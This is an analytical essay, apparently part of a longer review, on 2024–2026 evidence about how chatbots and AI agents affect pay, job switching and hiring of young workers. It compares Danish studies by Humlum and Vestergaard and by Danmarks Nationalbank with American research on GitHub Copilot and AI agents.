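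Both versions use the same surveys, and the later one adds six months of register data, so the new emphasis is mostly a matter of interpretation. The National Bureau of Economic Research now lists Humlum and Vestergaard's paper under its 2026 title, with the 2% limit. RePEc, a widely used index of economics papers, still lists the 2025 title and abstract under the same paper number, with the 1% limit and the claim of weak pass-through.

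## Jobs, young workers and the evidence of 2026

In the title of the March 2026 revision, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, the still waters are pay and recorded hours, and the rapid currents are changes inside workplaces, such as employers' chatbot initiatives and workers' new tasks. Humlum and Vestergaard argue that these changes help explain why pay and hours have stayed the same. For example, an accountant might save two hours a week by using a chatbot and spend them checking AI-drafted reports, which would change her job without changing her hours or pay.

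They compare this with earlier technologies such as computers. Firms first spent time and money on training and reorganising work, and the gains showed up in economic statistics only later. Economists call this a productivity J-curve. To support the argument, Humlum and Vestergaard report that workers who save more time are also more likely to have taken on new tasks.

The argument is plausible, but a simpler explanation fits the evidence equally well. If chatbots save little time, pay and hours will stay flat whether or not anyone reorganises the work. Even where employers encouraged chatbot use and provided a company chatbot and training, fewer than one in five users had new tasks. A J-curve also implies a later rise, which data ending in December 2024 cannot show.

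### Moves into new occupations

Occupation is the only outcome in the registers that changed with chatbot use. Humlum and Vestergaard measured how many hours a month each worker had spent in the occupation they held in December 2024. Someone who left a shop for an IT support desk in March 2024, for example, has no hours in IT support before that date and full-time hours after it. Between ChatGPT's release and December 2024, these hours rose more for adopters than for non-adopters, by about 4% of a full-time job. That is roughly equivalent to an extra 4 in every 100 adopters changing occupation.

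When Humlum and Vestergaard subtract a separate trend for adopters, the estimate for 2024 falls to 1.3%, but is still about 4% for daily users. The link is clearest in IT support and, to some extent, office work, where newcomers need no licence and can often choose their own tools. It is absent among teachers and accountants, who need years of formal education. Employers' chatbot policies make little difference to the link.

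The earnings of adopters who switched grew 12 percentage points faster between November 2022 and December 2024 than those of other people in Denmark who had a job in both months. These adopters tended to move into better-paid occupations where chatbots are more useful. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that chatbots may give newcomers expertise they would otherwise lack, and that this could eventually raise pay more widely.

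This does not show that chatbots caused the gain. The comparison is with everyone else who had a job. Most of them presumably stayed in the same occupation, while people who change occupation often do so because the new job pays more. A comparison with non-adopters who also switched would be more informative. The move to better-paid occupations accounts for only 3 of the 12 points, so most of the gain comes from something else, perhaps promotions, longer hours or the fact that many people who switch are young.

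The sample also favours successful moves. All respondents worked in one of the 11 occupations when Humlum and Vestergaard drew the sample in June 2024, so the study mainly captures people who moved into these occupations. It would miss a marketing assistant who lost her job in 2023 and took a lower-paid one in a warehouse.

It is also unclear whether people began using chatbots before or after they changed jobs. The survey did not record when they started, and someone new to a job may turn to a chatbot because there is so much to learn. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge this possibility. They also point out that adopters did not switch jobs more than others before ChatGPT, which counts against the idea that adopters are simply more prone to switching. But the same pattern could appear if new jobs lead people to use chatbots. Newcomers probably need less help as they settle in, so people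 who switched in 2021 might be no more likely than their colleagues to use chatbots by late 2024.

Too few people switched to affect average pay much. Even if chatbots caused the entire 12% gain, 4 extra switchers per 100 adopters would raise adopters' average earnings by only about half a percent (0.04 × 12 = 0.48), well within the 2% limit.

### The decline in jobs for young workers

The best-known evidence that AI is already reducing employment concerns young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll records to show that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen sharply in AI-exposed occupations since 2022. Employment of older workers in those occupations held steady or rose, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

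Humlum and Vestergaard found the same pattern in Denmark when they used the same age groups. Employment of young workers fell among software developers, legal professionals, marketing professionals and several other occupations among the 11. People aged 22 to 25 held about 8% of the jobs in these occupations in October 2022, and their share had fallen by about 0.6 percentage points by December 2024.

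The American study classifies occupations by whether AI could help with their tasks, not by whether employers use it. This makes it hard to separate the effect of AI from that of anything else that affected the same occupations after 2022. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) shows how large such other effects can be. It covers big companies that use GitHub, a platform for storing and reviewing software code. At those that never bought its AI coding assistant, GitHub Copilot, the average monthly hiring rate still fell from 2.7% to 1.8% between January 2022 and December 2024.

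Humlum and Vestergaard could go further because they knew which employers encouraged chatbot use. If chatbots were replacing young workers, the young workers' share of jobs should have fallen most at those workplaces. They found no such extra fall, and their estimates are precise enough to exclude one of more than a third of a percentage point. Total hours at these workplaces did not change either, and the estimates exclude effects above 2%. People who had worked there since before ChatGPT were no more likely than others to lose hours or leave their occupation. The results were the same where employers also provided a company chatbot and training.

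Humlum and Vestergaard use these limits to calculate the most that chatbot adoption could have contributed to the overall decline. About 43% of workplaces encourage chatbots, so an extra fall of 0.33 points at each of them would lower the overall share by 0.14 points (0.43 × 0.33). That maximum is nearly a quarter of the 0.6-point decline, though they call it small. Their central estimate is close to zero.

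This comparison, like the one between users' and non-users' pay, misses any effect that is the same for both groups. A firm that has not adopted AI may still stop hiring graduates because its managers expect chatbots to do the work soon, or it may lose customers to a competitor that uses AI. Humlum and Vestergaard call this problem the "missing intercept". They mention hiring freezes in anticipation of AI and the state of the economy as possible causes of the Danish decline.

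Humlum and Vestergaard think that effects on non-adopters are small, partly because the 11 occupations' share of the economy has been stable and because of what non-adopters themselves report. They cite the same evidence on pay. They also use a model of the labour market in which adopters affect other employers only if the adopters' own employment or pay changes.

These are good reasons to doubt a large effect on the occupations as a whole, but weaker reasons to doubt one on young workers. Young workers hold only 8% of the jobs, so they could lose many of them without much effect on the total. The survey covered people in work, so it missed graduates whom nobody hired. And the argument from the model does not apply to a manager who freezes hiring in anticipation of AI.

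### The central bank's study

In September 2026, Denmark's central bank, Danmarks Nationalbank, published *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), which also separates adopters from non-adopters but finds a clear difference in employment. The study combines Statistics Denmark's survey of firms' IT use with monthly employment records. It compares firms that first reported using AI in 2023, when only 15% of surveyed firms did so, with firms in the same industry that reported no AI use.

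They projected each firm's employment trend from 2021 and 2022 forward and measured how far the firm later departed from it. For example, an adopter on course for 60 employees by late 2025 might have had 51, a shortfall of 15%, while a similar non-adopter on the same course had 57, a shortfall of 5%. The gap between them would be 10 percentage points, even if the adopter never dismissed anyone.

The actual gap was about 6% after two years and 11% by late 2025. It came entirely from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent employees. Employment at these firms ended up about 15% below its earlier path relative to non-adopters, while larger adopters stayed on trend. The smaller firms hired fewer people but did not lose more, and the shortfall was greater among young, university-educated workers. In AI-exposed occupations, employment at adopters fell about 25% below trend, compared with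 7% in other occupations. Wages did not change.

Bonin and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. A firm's decision to use AI and its hiring plans may both be part of a wider strategy, such as cutting costs.

The projected trend is another weakness. A straight line fitted to 2021 and 2022 will almost automatically match those years closely, so the good fit before 2023 is only mildly reassuring. If adopters had grown unusually fast in those two years and then returned to their normal growth rate, they would fall further below the line each year, which is roughly the pattern in the data.

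The concentration in exposed occupations is the best evidence that AI played a part. The result also does not seem to depend on one comparison. In an earlier version of the study, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler's *Prompting Change* (2026), the fall was about 8% over two years, and about 14% after they reweighted the non-adopters to resemble adopters in size, pay and hours before 2023.

Signe Krogstrup, one of the bank's governors, said the expected transformation "has begun in Denmark", according to Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026). She also said overall employment showed no clear effect, which suggested that people these firms would have hired had found work elsewhere. Computerworld's *Nationalbanken slår fast* (2026) quotes her as saying that young people and graduates often get routine tasks, which AI can more easily take over.

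Other studies of firms, however, have not found that AI reduces employment. At about the same time, the business organisation Dansk Industri concluded that AI creates jobs (Johannesson 2026, *Tager AI dit job?*, in the newspaper Jyllands-Posten). Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) found in *AI adoption, productivity and employment* that AI adoption across Europe raised labour productivity by 4% without reducing firms' employment.

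Differences in data may explain some of the disagreement. When Bonin and colleagues repeated their analysis with annual company accounts, which most studies of adoption use, the margin of error ran from about −8% to +5%, too wide to detect the gap they had found in the monthly records.

### Can both Danish results be right?

Neither Xinhua nor B.T.'s *Analyse* (2026) includes a response from Humlum or Vestergaard to the central bank's findings, and the two do not appear to have published one. Their paper came out six months earlier. The studies differ in several ways that could explain the conflicting results.

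| | Humlum and Vestergaard's workplace analysis | The central bank's study |
|---|---|---|
| Adopters | Workplaces where workers said in late 2024 that their employer encouraged chatbots | Firms that first reported using AI in 2023 |
| Coverage | About 7,000 workplaces with staff in 11 exposed occupations, including public employers | About 4,000 firms, from a population with at least ten employees |
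| Comparison group | Workplaces that did not encourage chatbots | Firms in the same industry that reported no AI use, with each firm measured against its own earlier trend |
| End of data | December 2024 | Late 2025 |
| Effect on employment | None detected, with effects above 2% excluded | 11% below trend, relative to non-adopters |

The end date explains only part of the difference. The gap the central bank found had already reached about 6% after two years, around the time the other study's data end. The extra year can explain the growth from 6% to 11%, but not the first 6%.

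Firm size is a more promising explanation. In Humlum and Vestergaard's sample, about 28% of workers were in the public sector and only about 10% were in private firms with fewer than 25 employees. If smaller firms were the only ones to cut back on hiring, a sample with so many schools, public offices and large companies could easily show no effect. Separate estimates for firms with fewer than 100 employees would test this directly.

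The definition of adoption probably matters too. Many employers still restricted ChatGPT in late 2023, so some of the workplaces that encouraged chatbots a year later had done so for only a few months. The comparison workplaces also had chatbot users, since about 41% of workers had used one even where the employer had taken no initiative. Both problems would make a real effect look smaller. The central bank's comparison separates adopters from non-adopters more clearly, although employees at firms that reported no AI use may have used chatbots without their managers knowing.

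The remaining difficulty is that firms that adopt AI differ from other firms. Raymond and Dillon found that early buyers of GitHub Copilot had been hiring more than other firms before it was launched. If such firms keep growing, comparing them with other firms can hide a fall in hiring caused by AI. This is a risk for Humlum and Vestergaard, although workplaces with different chatbot policies had followed similar paths before ChatGPT. Comparing adopters with their own past can instead exaggerate the fall caused by AI if their growth would have slowed anyway, which is a risk for the central bank.

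To avoid this problem, Raymond and Dillon compared firms whose GitHub contracts came up for review early with firms still waiting for their reviews. Large companies review these contracts on a fixed schedule, and adding a new product is easier during a review. The schedules predate Copilot, so they should be unrelated to a firm's hiring plans. Raymond had been a discussant of Humlum and Vestergaard's paper, and Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

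A year after a review, firms were 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot, and their monthly hiring of technical staff was 7.6% lower. The review changed the decision of only about one firm in five, so the effect on those firms must have been much larger. Raymond and Dillon estimate that these firms' quarterly technical hiring fell by 29%. Their hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40%, while their hiring of experienced ones did not change.

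This is stronger evidence than either Danish study offers that an AI tool can reduce hiring of young workers. But the lost hires amounted to less than 0.2% of the firms' total workforce per quarter, and the number of technical staff had not measurably changed after a year. Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out only changes in monthly job creation and destruction above 0.5% of employment. The two measures are not identical, but the Danish data would probably not have shown a fall in hiring this small.

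Both Danish studies found no effect on wages and little sign of one on total employment. Bonin and colleagues attribute only about a quarter of the relative job losses in AI-exposed industries to AI adoption, because firms of all kinds in those industries were shrinking. The most plausible way to reconcile the studies is that smaller firms that adopted AI early did hire less, but this explains only a minor part of the decline in jobs for young workers. It remains uncertain how much of those firms' shortfall in hiring is due to AI.

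### AI agents and hiring since 2025

Humlum and Vestergaard's data end just before AI agents became common. Agents can carry out a task in several steps, for example by searching a database, running code and editing files, rather than only answering questions as some chatbots do. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) tracks their spread on OpenRouter, a service that gives users access to hundreds of AI models. Agents' share of the tokens used there, the small pieces of text that models process, rose from 0.3% in January 2025 to 8.5% that September and 76.8% in September 2026.

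Borri and colleagues then examined 34.8 million American job advertisements from listed companies. They estimated each company's exposure to agents from how closely its share price moved with weekly growth in agent use, without observing which companies used agents. They compared companies before and after September 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0, a more capable version of its coding agent. Companies with exposure one standard deviation higher had 4.73% lower growth in job advertisements over the next six months. The difference came from non-senior jobs, and advertised wages did not fall.

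More exposed companies had not been advertising fewer jobs before the release, which supports a link with agents. But share prices reflect investors' expectations as well as what companies do, and job advertisements don't measure hiring directly. The result is an early sign that agents may affect junior hiring more than chatbots did, so the Danish results from 2024 may not apply to the tools of 2026.

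### "Making AI Productive"

Vestergaard's next project with Humlum, Evan K. Rose and Tian Ren is "Making AI Productive: Evidence from the Danish Economy". They do not appear to have released a paper, a description of the design or any results. The title suggests the project is about what employers need to do to benefit from AI, but it is unclear whether it includes a new survey, an experiment or data on agents.

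If the project does measure productivity, it may be able to use more recent company accounts than those in the March 2026 paper, which ended in 2022. By June 2026, Bonin and colleagues had Danish company accounts up to 2024, which cover the first two years after ChatGPT's release.
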